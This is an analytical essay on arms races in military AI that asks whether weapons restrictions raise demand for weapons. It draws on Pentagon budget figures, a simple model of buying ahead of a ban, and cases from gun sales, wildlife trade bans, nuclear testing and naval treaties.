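# Arms races in military AI, and whether restricting weapons increases the demand for them

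## What an arms race is, what counts as a restriction, and what the claim says

An arms race is a contest in which rival states increase or improve their weapons in response to each other. The usual examples are British and German warship building before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Over the past decade, politicians, journalists and researchers have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces use to steer drones, pick out targets, break into computer networks and analyse intelligence. In 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons.

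Warnings like that one usually come with a call for limits, which meets an objection much older than AI, that limits backfire. The argument is that rivals buy weapons before a ban takes effect, arm because they expect cheating, or build for themselves what a supplier won't sell them, and that small states and armed groups follow. If the objection is right, limiting military AI would leave the world with more of it. But people who argue about this often mean different things by "restriction" and "demand", and defining those words resolves some of the disagreement.

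### Restrictions, agreed and imposed

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. Non-proliferation agreements, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, try to keep states from acquiring the underlying technology. Bans, such as those on landmines and cluster munitions, leave the technology available but forbid states from making or stockpiling the weapon. Limitation treaties cap how many weapons each side may hold in peacetime, and rules of use govern what armies may do with a weapon in war. An agreement can be a treaty, a custom that becomes law, or a non-binding declaration. It can also be tacit, when two enemies hold back and each notices that the other is doing the same.

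"Restriction" is a wider term that means any rule that limits having, making, selling or using a weapon, including export controls that one government imposes alone and terms that a supplier writes into a contract. AI requires the wider term because private companies do most of the investing and can themselves refuse some uses of their products. A state that signs a treaty has at least some reason to want the limit, while a state whose supplier cuts it off has none, so the two probably behave differently.

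A threatened restriction is one that buyers expect but that is not yet in force. Buyers who expect a ban next year have a deadline, but can still buy openly until then. Once the ban applies, they have to do without, switch to another weapon or cheat. A rush of orders before a ban is therefore evidence about the effects of the announcement and the length of the notice period, but not about whether the ban worked afterwards.

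### What military AI covers

The phrase "military AI" covers at least four sorts of use, including autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval once activated. Paul Scharre of CNAS led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on these weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he dated one type, automated air and missile defences, to at least the 1980s. Warships carry them because people cannot react in time to several incoming missiles. Scharre also said that human operators were still steering most of the drones on the Ukrainian front by remote control, so not every drone is an autonomous weapon.

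Targeting and decision support is software that finds or ranks things for a person to act on. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, describes Ukrainian forces identifying targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video, hacked security cameras and mobile phones. The idea dates back at least to the 1980s, when the Soviet Union ran a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the stocks in blood banks. Scharre says the KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so they filled the system with worthless information.

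Cyber operations are attacks on computer networks and the defence of them, and Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there because everything already happens at machine speed. Surveillance means watching people and places, and it is the use for which armies, police forces and border guards are most likely to want the same product. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict decision support, cyber operations or surveillance, even where the same underlying software served all of them. Because dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, is so widespread, a restriction has to apply to a particular use rather than to the technology itself.

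### Is the present contest an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) flatly rejects the idea that countries are in an AI arms race. He argues this partly on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and that most of the advantage it brings a country may come through its civilian economy. He quotes Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". On this view, countries are competing over adoption, meaning whose institutions can put a widely available technology to good use. Scharre still held that position in the 2025 interview.

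The other part of Scharre's case is about spending and relies on a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time. The states had to be of roughly comparable strength and have closely linked foreign policies, and the growth had to come from their rivalry rather than domestic forces. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in arms races at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry, but says they do not meet the one about spending because AI made up only about 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget in 2020.

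Scharre doesn't think this makes the competition safe. He prefers to call it a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm too. He also thinks something like an arms race in speed is possible, where each side automates more of its decisions to keep up with the other and both end up with less control.

Many people think "arms race" in its ordinary sense fits military AI. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* describes an actual arms race in AI-powered military technology as already under way. In Ferguson's comparison of national build-ups, Chinese manufacturers may make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026 and Ukraine expects to make ten million, while an American plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027. The comparison is loose because the Chinese figure covers manufacturers' total output rather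 than the army's purchases. It also shows a gap without showing that any country's orders respond to another's. Buyers' statements are better evidence of such a response. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Hegseth has a budget to defend, so his words should be discounted somewhat, but in an arms race one would expect buyers to give rivalry as their reason for hurrying, as he does.

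Wallace's condition about forces at home is the hardest to apply to AI. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that profit drives AI development and that the leading companies are not building weapons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the race story to the industry. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the technology executive Eric Schmidt and with many industry insiders among its members, asked for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. If lobbying produced the growth in spending, Wallace would not count it toward an arms race. But the commission argued from China's plans and progress, so the effects of rivalry and lobbying are hard to separate.

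Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects to the word "race" for a different reason. Going fast is an advantage in a race, and she doubts that going fast with AI is clearly good even for the country that does it. Her objection is about whether countries are acting wisely, and they could be mistaken about what they stand to gain and still be arming against each other.

### Does the one per cent estimate survive 2026?

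In the October 2025 interview Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget, which was about right at the time. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) gives a request of $13.4 billion, mostly for aerial drones, out of a total of $1.01 trillion. The Department of War's (formerly the Department of Defense's) *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), published six months after the interview, gives much larger figures.

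| Budget year | What the figure counts | Amount | Share of the defence total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development (outside estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 (request) | AI and autonomy | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2027 (request) | AI infrastructure and smaller AI programmes | $48.9 billion | 3.4% |
| 2027 (request) | The same, plus drones, drone logistics and defences against drones | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

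The shares for 2026 and 2027 were calculated by division, and the 2027 rows count only the "mandatory" part of the request, which is outside the regular annual budget. The rows don't measure quite the same thing, and the last one is generous because it includes shooting down drones and leasing warehouses to supply them, which are not obviously AI. Even on the narrow count, the share the Pentagon now wants to spend is more than three times the one Scharre gave.

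Congress may not provide this money. The administration put it into a $350 billion package that needs its own bill, separate from the regular spending bill, and Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported in early December 2026 that the separate bill appeared to have hit a dead end. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts drones and counter-drone systems at $6.2 billion in the Senate committee's regular bill, or around 0.6 per cent of that bill, against the $53.6 billion that the department requested for its drone programme. So the estimate is wrong about what the Pentagon is asking for, but it may yet turn out roughly right about what Congress pays for.

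A new technology's share of the budget is not quite the right test, because Wallace's threshold applies to growth in total military spending. The share can be small or large whether or not the total is growing quickly. American spending growth looks much more like an arms race now than it did in 2021. The Department of War's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget* announced a request 13 per cent above the year before, and for 2027 the U.S. government asked for a rise of 44 per cent. Adjusting for inflation would bring the 13 per cent rise down close to Wallace's threshold, but would make little difference to the 44 per cent rise.

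The increase does not settle whether there is an AI arms race. Much of it has nothing to do with AI. The mandatory request includes $113.1 billion for the defence industrial base, more than for AI and autonomy combined. Wallace's strict definition also requires at least two states to speed up at once because of each other. American figures alone cannot establish this, so an AI arms race remains unproven by his definition. The looser definition at the start of this section sets no threshold, so the term fits wherever someone can show one state responding to another.

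Scharre wants officials to stop using the label "arms race", because a military that believes it is in a race may skimp on testing. For whether restrictions backfire, the important thing is how buyers respond to each other. If they watch each other, a restriction that prompts one to buy more will prompt the others too, and a small perverse effect could grow into a large one. Likewise, a restriction that leads one buyer to buy less could lead several to do so.

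### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that restrictions usually increase demand for the weapons they restrict, and the weak form is that they can do so under conditions one can state in advance. The weak form needs a few well-documented cases and an account of what they had in common. The strong form has to hold across a fair sample of restrictions, including those that drew no notable response.

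One can easily argue for the weak form and then conclude as if one had shown the strong one. But if restrictions backfire only under certain conditions, such as when the notice period is long or nobody can check compliance, negotiators can shorten the notice period or try to make compliance easier to check. Only the strong form gives a general reason not to restrict military AI.

A restriction could increase demand in three ways. First, buyers may acquire a weapon before the rule takes effect, or switch to one the rule doesn't cover. Second, a state may arm because it expects its rivals to break the rule in secret. Third, a state that can no longer buy a technology may start making it at home, possibly on a larger scale than it would ever have bought. These depend on different premises, and evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, a country building its own chips after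 an export ban is not evidence about whether treaty members cheat.

### Four outcomes that "demand" runs together

Suppose a government plans to buy 1,000 attack drones over five years, 200 a year, and then learns that a ban will probably start in year three.

- **Earlier purchases.** It buys 500 in each of the first two years and then stops. Annual orders have more than doubled and the newspapers report a surge, but the total is still 1,000.
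- **More purchases.** It sees its neighbours hurrying too, takes fright, and buys 1,500.
- **Different weapons.** It buys 400 drones on the old schedule and puts the rest of the money into armed ground robots, which the ban doesn't mention.
- **Different holders.** It obeys the ban, and the factory's unsold stock finds its way to an armed group that never signed anything.

If demand means how much of a weapon actors try to acquire, only the government that buys 1,500 drones has clearly increased its demand. Buying early changes when a government gets its weapons. This can still do harm, because the weapons will be available if war breaks out sooner, and the government may keep buying if the ban never comes. Substitution lowers demand for the restricted weapon, and whether anyone is better off depends on what replaces it. When weapons change hands, the danger can increase even if the total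 number of weapons falls.

What actors end up holding is also separate from how much they want. A state that loses its foreign supplier may spend heavily on a domestic programme and have very little to show for it ten years later, so that its demand has risen while its arsenal has shrunk. Both sides of the debate over export controls can cite such a state accurately, opponents for its programme and supporters for its smaller arsenal.

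### Why it is hard to show that a restriction caused anything

States try to limit weapons that worry them, and they or their rivals are probably already buying those weapons. This creates a common-cause problem, because the same danger prompts both the restriction and the buying. CNAS says a primary motive of the states that signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to avoid a costly naval arms race. Someone who only compared the dates of treaties and shipbuilding would find the treaty close to a period of heavy building, and might blame it for the arms race it was meant to end.

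The selection problem works in the other direction, because states tend to sign treaties they already meant to keep, and their good behaviour afterwards may owe little to the treaty. CNAS observes that many successful agreements concern weapons that are not particularly effective. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held very well, but it permits lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so armies gave up little. Their restraint is weak evidence about the effect of banning a weapon they badly wanted.

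Selection can't be the full explanation, however. Chemical weapons have military value, if only because the threat of them forces the enemy to fight in gas masks, yet most states have refrained from using them. CNAS attributes this to the suffering the weapons cause and the fear that an enemy would retaliate in kind. It seems unlikely that none of those states had any use for them in the first place.

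Counting cases shows little about how restrictions affect demand, because the common-cause problem makes them look as if they raise it and the selection problem makes them look as if they lower it. A list of treaties followed by build-ups and a list of treaties followed by restraint could both be accurate without showing what the treaties did. Mistaken fears add another difficulty. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that governments can arm against rival capabilities that turn out to have been exaggerated, as they sometimes did in the nuclear competition. An analysis therefore has to account for the danger buyers believed in when they placed the order, although historians may know much more about the actual danger.

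Useful evidence must help us estimate what buyers would have done without the restriction. A good comparison would be between two states that faced the same threat, where the restriction covered only one of them. Another would be between one state's orders for the restricted weapon and its orders for a similar weapon that stayed legal, but if the state moved money from the first to the second, the gap would overstate the fall in demand. Supply cut-offs that happened for reasons unrelated to the buyer, such as a change of government in the selling country, are valuable because they avoid much of the common-cause problem.

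The timing of orders also helps show what caused them. If expectation of a ban drove the orders, they should jump when the ban becomes likely, not when the rival tests its new weapon. If buyers merely ordered early, orders should later fall below their old level by about as much as they had risen above it. Where a programme was secret, the best evidence may be records of what officials planned before the restriction and the reasons they gave one another for changing the plan.

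No treaty in force bans autonomous weapons, and the US Department of War attributes its drone programme to lessons from recent wars. But if states signed a ban in 2027, a chart of the Pentagon's drone requests would show a steep climb just before the signature, which could easily be mistaken for buying ahead of the ban.

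## Buying before a ban, and building what the ban leaves out

A threatened ban gives buyers a reason to hurry only if four conditions hold. Buyers must expect the ban, expect to keep what they already own once it takes effect, be able to buy before then, and be unsure whether they will need the weapon later. The last condition matters because a buyer who was sure of needing the weapon would probably have bought it already. People who warn about a rush tend to show only that buyers expect the ban, and assume the other three conditions.

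### When it pays to buy early

Suppose a weapon costs 40 and is worth 100 to a government that needs it, and there is an even chance that the need will arise. A government that buys now spends 40 and gets 100 half the time, so it gains 10 on average. A government that waits until it knows whether it needs the weapon buys only if it does, so it gains 60 half the time, or 30 on average. Waiting is therefore better if no ban is expected.

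Now suppose a ban arrives with probability q before the government learns whether it needs the weapon. A government that bought early keeps its weapon and still gains 10 on average. One that waits can buy only if the ban doesn't come, so its average gain falls to 30(1 − q). The two gains are equal when q is two thirds. Below that, a sensible government still waits, even if it thinks a ban is somewhat more likely than not.

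If the ban also includes confiscation of existing stock, buying early is always worse than waiting. The early buyer pays 40 whether or not the ban comes, but gets the use of the weapon only if it doesn't, so its average gain is 50(1 − q) − 40. This is less than the average gain from waiting, 30(1 − q), for every value of q. Even with a full refund, the early buyer's average gain would be only 10(1 − q), which is never better than waiting.

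The two-thirds figure depends on how likely the need is. If the weapon costs c, is worth v and has a chance p of proving necessary, buying early pays once q exceeds c(1 − p) divided by p(v − c). With the same cost and value as before:

| Chance of needing the weapon | Gain from buying now | Gain from waiting, if no ban comes | Chance of a ban above which buying early pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 24 | never pays |
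| 50% | 10 | 30 | 67% |
| 60% | 20 | 36 | 44% |
| 80% | 40 | 48 | 17% |

A rush to buy before a ban adds to the total number of weapons only if some governments would otherwise never have bought one. With the same numbers, ten governments with an 80 per cent chance of needing the weapon buy ten if they rush and about eight if they wait. At 50 per cent, they buy ten instead of about five. Rushes are easiest to set off when governments will probably need the weapon anyway, so those rushes mostly bring purchases forward. A rush that adds a lot to the total requires a much more credible threat of a ban.

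A rival's purchase can also make buying early worthwhile. Suppose two neighbours each put the chance of a ban at 50 per cent and their own chance of needing the weapon at 50 per cent. Neither should buy early. If one buys anyway and the other raises its estimate of need to 60 per cent, the chance of a ban above which it should buy early drops to 44 per cent, so it should buy too.

### Guns

The best measurements of buying ahead of a restriction come from the FBI's monthly counts of the background checks that licensed American gun dealers run on customers. American gun-control bills mostly let people keep the guns they have, so the premise that a restriction exempts existing stock usually holds.

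Depetris-Chauvin (2015), in *Fear of Obama*, compared a proxy for gun purchases with Obama's chances of winning the 2008 presidential election. Monthly estimates of those chances, a rough stand-in for q, came from prices on futures markets where traders bet on the winner. The paper found that purchases rose with Obama's chances, and that this effect was larger than the effect of the worsening economy. Fear of future gun control explained at least part of the rise. The evidence that racial prejudice drove it was less conclusive.

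Another comparison is between mass shootings that lead to serious talk of new laws and those that don't. Levine and McKnight, in *Why gun sales spike after (some) shootings*, looked for unusual jumps in background checks since 1998, after adjusting for trend and season. After a gunman attacked the Sandy Hook primary school in December 2012, Americans bought 3 million more guns than expected over five months, equal to about six weeks of ordinary sales. They bought 1.7 million more than expected after the San Bernardino attack of 2015, about 500,000 more after Obama's election in 2008, and 400,000 more after the attacks of September 2001. But sales didn't jump after the 2017 shootings at Las Vegas and Sutherland Springs, two of the worst in modern American history. Donald Trump was president then, his party controlled Congress, and few people expected a new federal law.

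Two shootings in one year are a small sample, but *The Effects of Mass Shootings on Gun Sales* (Pak, 2022) covers 59 mass public shootings and background checks in 49 states from 1999 to 2016. Sales rose for three to six months after shootings, but the link was statistically significant only under Democratic presidents. Fear of new gun laws would explain this pattern, but so would people arming to protect themselves because they think Democrats are weak on crime, as Pak notes. Levine and McKnight found that Google searches for "buy gun" jumped after each of Obama's announcements following Sandy Hook and dropped when the Senate voted his bill down in April 2013. The bill's failure didn't make anyone safer from criminals, so the drop suggests that people were worried about the law.

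It is harder to say whether buyers got more guns or just got them sooner. Depetris-Chauvin argues that the 2008 surge permanently raised the number of guns in circulation. Pak found no rise in the share of people who own guns, and concludes that existing owners were stockpiling. Both can be right if the same people ended up with more guns each. The model predicts roughly this for buyers who are unsure of their need. The result is awkward for supporters of gun control, because the additional guns stayed in circulation even though the federal restriction never came.

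Some of the surge was impulsive rather than planned. Fourteen American states make buyers wait between two days and six months to collect a handgun. Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, compared the change in handgun sales in states with and without such delays during the six months after the 2012 election. Sales in the states with delays were 14 per cent lower, relative to the others, although people there searched online for guns just as much. A buyer planning years ahead would be unlikely to give up over a few days' wait, so Koenig and Schindler attribute much of the gap to impulse. They also estimated that homicide rates were 3 per cent lower in the states with delays, which they revised to 2 per cent in the journal version (Koenig and Schindler, 2023).

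A rush to buy can also make the restriction less likely to pass, because recent buyers are ready to oppose it. *Influence of pro-firearms group in state legislatures depends on citizens' demand* (Diepenbrock, 2017) reports University of Kansas research on the period after 2008, when many state legislatures loosened their gun laws. The research found that the National Rifle Association's spending had more influence in states where gun sales had surged.

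### Endangered animals

The international wildlife trade is closer to arms control in that governments negotiate the bans. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, a member state proposes a ban, the others vote, and the ban takes effect months later. Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues argued in *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* (2007) that last-minute bans can increase trading. Bans took effect 240 to 420 days after they were proposed, and according to ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*, trade tended to rise during that time as dealers tried to beat the deadline. The Student Zone's *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading* (2007) adds that the increase was in legal imports, and that more fieldwork was needed to determine the effect on wild populations.

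The Wire Science's *Are Wildlife Trade Bans Doing the Opposite of What They Intend?* reports that traders sold about 2,800 Kleinmann's tortoises in 1994, the year before a ban. That was half of the estimated adult population, so the effect on the species must have been severe.

Susan Mainka of the World Conservation Union told ENN that delays don't always have this result. She noted that governments have made repeated proposals about elephants since 1989 without a similar response in the illegal trade. Her example doesn't quite address the finding, which concerned legal trade, but it is a good reason not to assume that every proposal starts a rush. Traders may also learn to ignore proposals after many have failed.

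The evidence on what happened after the bans is more favourable. In *Wildlife Trade Policy and the Decline of Wildlife*, Heid and Márquez-Ramos (2020) followed 7,379 animal populations in 158 countries between 1950 and 2015, comparing each population with its earlier size. Populations were about 20 per cent larger 11 to 15 years after CITES listed their species, and about 50 per cent larger after more than 20 years. Countries with strong enforcement accounted for the gain. Outright bans and milder trade limits raised numbers by similar amounts, though the milder limits worked sooner.

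Other findings are less favorable. Challender, Harrop and MacMillan (2015), in *Towards informed and multi-faceted wildlife trade interventions*, reviewed the treaty's record and found few measurable successes, which they blamed partly on the treaty's neglect of market forces. Research described by Emory University (2022) found that after a ban, the status of mammals improved on average while that of reptiles got worse. Still, Heid and Márquez-Ramos use a larger sample and make a serious attempt to account for governments listing species that are already in trouble. Taken with Rivalan's finding, their result suggests that a ban can cause a rush before it takes effect but do good over the following twenty years. If so, measuring only the year before the ban would make it look harmful when its overall effect is good.

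### What governments do differently

Governments differ from gun owners and tortoise dealers in ways that mostly make a rush before a ban less likely. A customer can buy a rifle in an afternoon, but a warship takes years to build, and a government has no reason to rush if the ban will take effect before the weapon is finished. Small drones and components are more like rifles because they can be acquired quickly, which is why firms that expect export controls stockpile AI chips.

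Governments also help write the restrictions. A major power can refuse to sign a treaty or hold out for a clause that protects the weapon it wants, while a gun owner has only one vote in a national election. A government has a reason to stock up before a ban only if it plans to comply or thinks staying out will hurt it. Arms treaties also often require states to destroy weapons they already have, as the conventions on chemical weapons and landmines do, whereas no American gun bill of the Obama years would have taken away the guns people already owned.

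The impulsive part of the gun surge probably doesn't carry over to governments either. Governments do sometimes panic, but they take months to agree a contract, so the budget process works a bit like a long compulsory waiting period for gun buyers.

Countries watch their rivals' weapons purchases, whereas one American buying a second rifle doesn't much alarm another. A rush to buy before a ban would therefore be harder to stop among countries than among individual buyers, though it would also be harder to start.

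### The last nuclear tests

Nuclear testing satisfies the four premises better than almost any other military activity. A test gives a government knowledge, which no treaty can take away. A state that already has bombs and a test site can prepare an explosion in weeks or months. Designers never know for certain which measurements they will want in ten years. If the prospect of an arms control ban ever leads governments to acquire more beforehand, the prospect of a test ban should, and governments did test more before test bans.

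In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear testing when talks on a test ban opened on 31 October. Between 12 September and the deadline, American crews in Nevada set off 37 explosions. Without them, the American total for the year would have been 40, not far above the 1957 total of 32. The Soviet Union had announced its own suspension in March, after a burst of tests, but it resumed testing at the end of September and continued into the first days of November. If a ban causes orders to jump, the jump should come when the ban becomes likely, as suggested in the previous section. The Nevada series fits that pattern very well.

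| Year | United States | Soviet Union | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 33 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 50 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 60 |

Whether the moratorium reduced testing depends on the period counted. From 1958 to 1960 the world carried out 119 tests, compared with 165 if it had kept to the 1957 rate. On those figures the moratorium cut testing, even including the rush to test before it began. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the United States followed within weeks. Extending the count to the end of 1962 gives 368 tests, against 275 at the 1957 rate. Counts differ by a few depending on how one treats safety trials and simultaneous blasts, but not enough to change the pattern. Nobody can say with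 much confidence how many tests there would have been without the moratorium, but assuming a constant 1957 rate favors the view that it backfired, because testing had been growing fast, from 33 tests in 1956 to 55 in 1957.

Long notice of a limit on nuclear testing led to a smaller rush in the 1970s. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit took effect at the end of March 1976, and the United States used the time before then to carry out several tests well above it.

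The next deadline was 1996, when governments had promised to finish the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. France had stopped testing in 1992, but in June 1995 President Chirac announced up to eight final tests, after which France would sign. The French military carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996. One stated purpose was to collect data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. China tested twice in 1995 and twice in 1996, and declared a halt the day after its last test.

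Neither case is much of a surge. France had also carried out six tests in 1991, and China had been testing about twice a year before the deadline approached. These look like tests the two governments had planned anyway and moved up, or refused to abandon, because of the deadline. Both governments then signed the treaty, and quite possibly neither would have done so without its final series of tests.

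India is the disputed case. It tested once, in 1974, and then waited 24 years before announcing five explosions in May 1998. One reading is that the test-ban treaty was much of the reason. The treaty could enter into force only if 44 named states ratified it, India among them, and it provided for a conference from September 1999 if some still had not. Indian officials thought they were running out of time to test, especially since other governments had made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995. Late that year, during the test-ban talks, India prepared its test site and stopped only after American satellites spotted the work and the United States objected. On the day of the first explosions in 1998, the government said it might accept some of the treaty's obligations, which is consistent with having tested to beat a deadline.

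The other reading starts with the March 1998 election, which brought the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party to power on a promise to introduce nuclear weapons. The tests followed within two months. Prime Minister Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton that India was responding to China and Pakistan, and Pakistan had tested a new medium-range missile in April. India had also refused to sign the test-ban treaty, so it had no legal deadline.

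The 1995 test preparations are the strongest evidence that the treaty influenced India, because the Congress party, then in office, had lived with an untested arsenal for years. The timing of the 1998 tests seems to owe much more to the change of government. Probably the treaty made Indian governments readier to test, and the election determined which one did. If so, the threatened restriction also contributed to Pakistan's tests, since Pakistan was answering India when it tested 17 days later. This would be about the most harmful rush to beat a ban in the history of arms control, and it shows how one country's rush can prompt another's.

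The burst of nuclear testing around the 1996 test ban treaty was still small compared with the drop that followed. France, China, India and Pakistan together announced 21 explosions between May 1995 and May 1998, fewer than the world set off in a typical year of the 1980s. Over the next 25 years, only North Korea announced any tests, six between 2006 and 2017. The world had averaged almost 40 a year from 1945 to 1998.

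The treaty doesn't fully explain this. It has never entered into force, and the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by September 1992, before negotiations on it began. The Cold War had ended and simulation was improving. The selection problem applies here because the largest testers signed a ban on something they had already stopped doing. But India and Pakistan, which never signed, have not tested again either. Even if the treaty explains only a modest part of the absence of tests, that part could easily outweigh the 21 explosions, nearly half of which were French and Chinese tests that might have gone ahead anyway.

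### Moving to what the rule permits

Buyers who obey a ban may spend the money on something it leaves out. Kubo, Mieno and colleagues (2025) measured this in a civilian market in *Banning Wildlife Trade Can Boost the Unregulated Trade of Threatened Species*, which uses 11 years of online sales to examine Japanese bans on trading three threatened species. They used weighted data on other species to estimate what would have happened without the bans. The bans pushed buyers towards threatened species that the rules didn't cover. This effect lasted more than a year with water bugs but faded within a year with salamanders and freshwater fish, according to IPP Media's *Banning wildlife trade can increase trade of other threatened species*. How far substitution goes evidently depends on what else is for sale.

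The classic military case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Navies had little to gain from building early, because a battleship started in the autumn of 1921 would have been scrapped. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference that November by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, many of them still under construction, and asked Britain and Japan for similar sacrifices.

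Japan did commission one ship in time, the battleship *Mutsu*, less than three weeks before the conference opened. Hughes had counted her as unfinished, but Japan insisted on keeping her. In return, the Americans completed two comparable ships and the British built two new ones. Each navy scrapped older vessels to compensate, so the totals barely changed, but together they ended up with five more of the most powerful battleships than Hughes had proposed.

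The navies built cruisers instead. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but set no limit on how many a navy could build. Most cruisers at the time were smaller and more lightly armed. Naval planners did not want their cruisers to face larger enemy ones, so the five navies began building to the treaty's limits, producing a type of ship that had hardly existed in 1921. A conference in Geneva failed to stop this in 1927. A further treaty finally capped the number of the heaviest cruisers in 1930, at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

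This episode shows that a limit can determine what states compete over next, and people who think arms control is futile often cite it. But total demand for large warships seems to have fallen, even though demand for cruisers rose. A British cruiser of the new type cost around £2 million, while the battleship *Nelson* had cost more than £7 million. After the two British ships that the treaty allowed, none of the signatories laid down another capital ship for ten years. Britain would also have wanted many cruisers even without the treaty, to guard its trade routes.

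The treaty's allowance for aircraft carriers may have mattered more in the long run. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished capital ships into carriers, and the Japanese pair took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The negotiators of 1921 thought they were limiting the most important ships afloat, and they could not have known how good a substitute carriers would become.

Whether substitution defeats a restriction depends on what the restriction was for. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, so the signatories moved their programmes underground. Substitution was nearly complete. The United States carried out 45 tests in 1964, compared with 47 in 1963, and countries worldwide went on to conduct around 1,500 underground tests in all. American military chiefs had made a vigorous underground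 programme a condition of supporting the treaty, so the loophole helped to get it ratified. The treaty did little to slow weapons development, but much of the public pressure for it had been about radioactive fallout, which then fell steeply.

SALT I, the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three, and so gained 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying larger missiles that carried up to ten. Both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while the agreement was in force.

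The agreement did not cause this. The United States had developed multiple warheads in the 1960s, largely to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and had begun to deploy them on the Minuteman III in 1970, two years before the signing. American negotiators left them out of the agreement partly because the United States was ahead. The freeze probably made multiple warheads more attractive, since they became the cheapest legal way to cover more targets, but both sides would have built them anyway. Because SALT I mostly failed to stop a programme that both sides wanted, it is a worse example of backfiring than the treaty of 1922, which led navies to build a particular type of cruiser.

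### Weapons built to give away

A government that expects negotiations has another reason to build weapons: to have something to give up. Diplomats call a weapon acquired for this purpose a bargaining chip. Unlike a government that buys early, the builder hopes not to keep the weapon. This strategy works best when a treaty will make states destroy what they have. Treaty designers therefore face a trade-off, because requiring destruction removes the incentive to stockpile before a ban but makes a stockpile useful in the negotiations. Hughes's offer in 1921 was persuasive because the United States had so many half-built ships.

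A bargaining chip is worth building if the other side fears it and the builder is willing to give it up. The best example of one that worked began in 1979, when NATO decided to place new American missiles in western Europe while offering talks about the Soviet missiles already aimed there. Deployment started in 1983. Under a 1987 treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Historians still argue over whether the deployment caused this or whether Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to end the competition regardless. Either way, demand rose temporarily, and the two sides ended up with far fewer missiles than before.

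Bargaining chips are hard to identify from the public record, because an official who wants a weapon for its own sake can win over doubters by calling it a bargaining chip. In 1970 the Nixon administration told sceptical senators that cutting Safeguard, a missile defence system, would weaken the American position in the SALT talks. The Senate funded it, and the 1972 treaty on missile defences did limit both sides severely. But the United States still finished its one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and Congress voted to close it almost as soon as it was working.

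Some weapons developed as bargaining chips are never traded away. Henry Kissinger, who ran American policy in the SALT talks, backed a long-range cruise missile in 1973 partly as something to trade with Moscow. The armed forces had shown little interest in it at first, but they came to value it and resisted giving it up. The Tomahawk missile that came out of the programme is still in service.

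## Arming because the other side may cheat

A government that has given up a weapon under a treaty can't be certain its rivals have given it up too. Critics of arms control argue that it will therefore arm in secret as insurance, and that its rivals will reason the same way. The argument has three premises: the government can't see whether its rivals comply, it would suffer badly if it alone went without the weapon, and the treaty makes it more afraid of its rivals than it would be if everyone could arm openly. Critics rarely defend the last premise, but if it is false, the government would have armed anyway, and the treaty would have failed without doing any harm.

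### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. He argued that states arm for their own safety because no higher authority protects them, and that they alarm each other by doing so, even if none of them wants a war.

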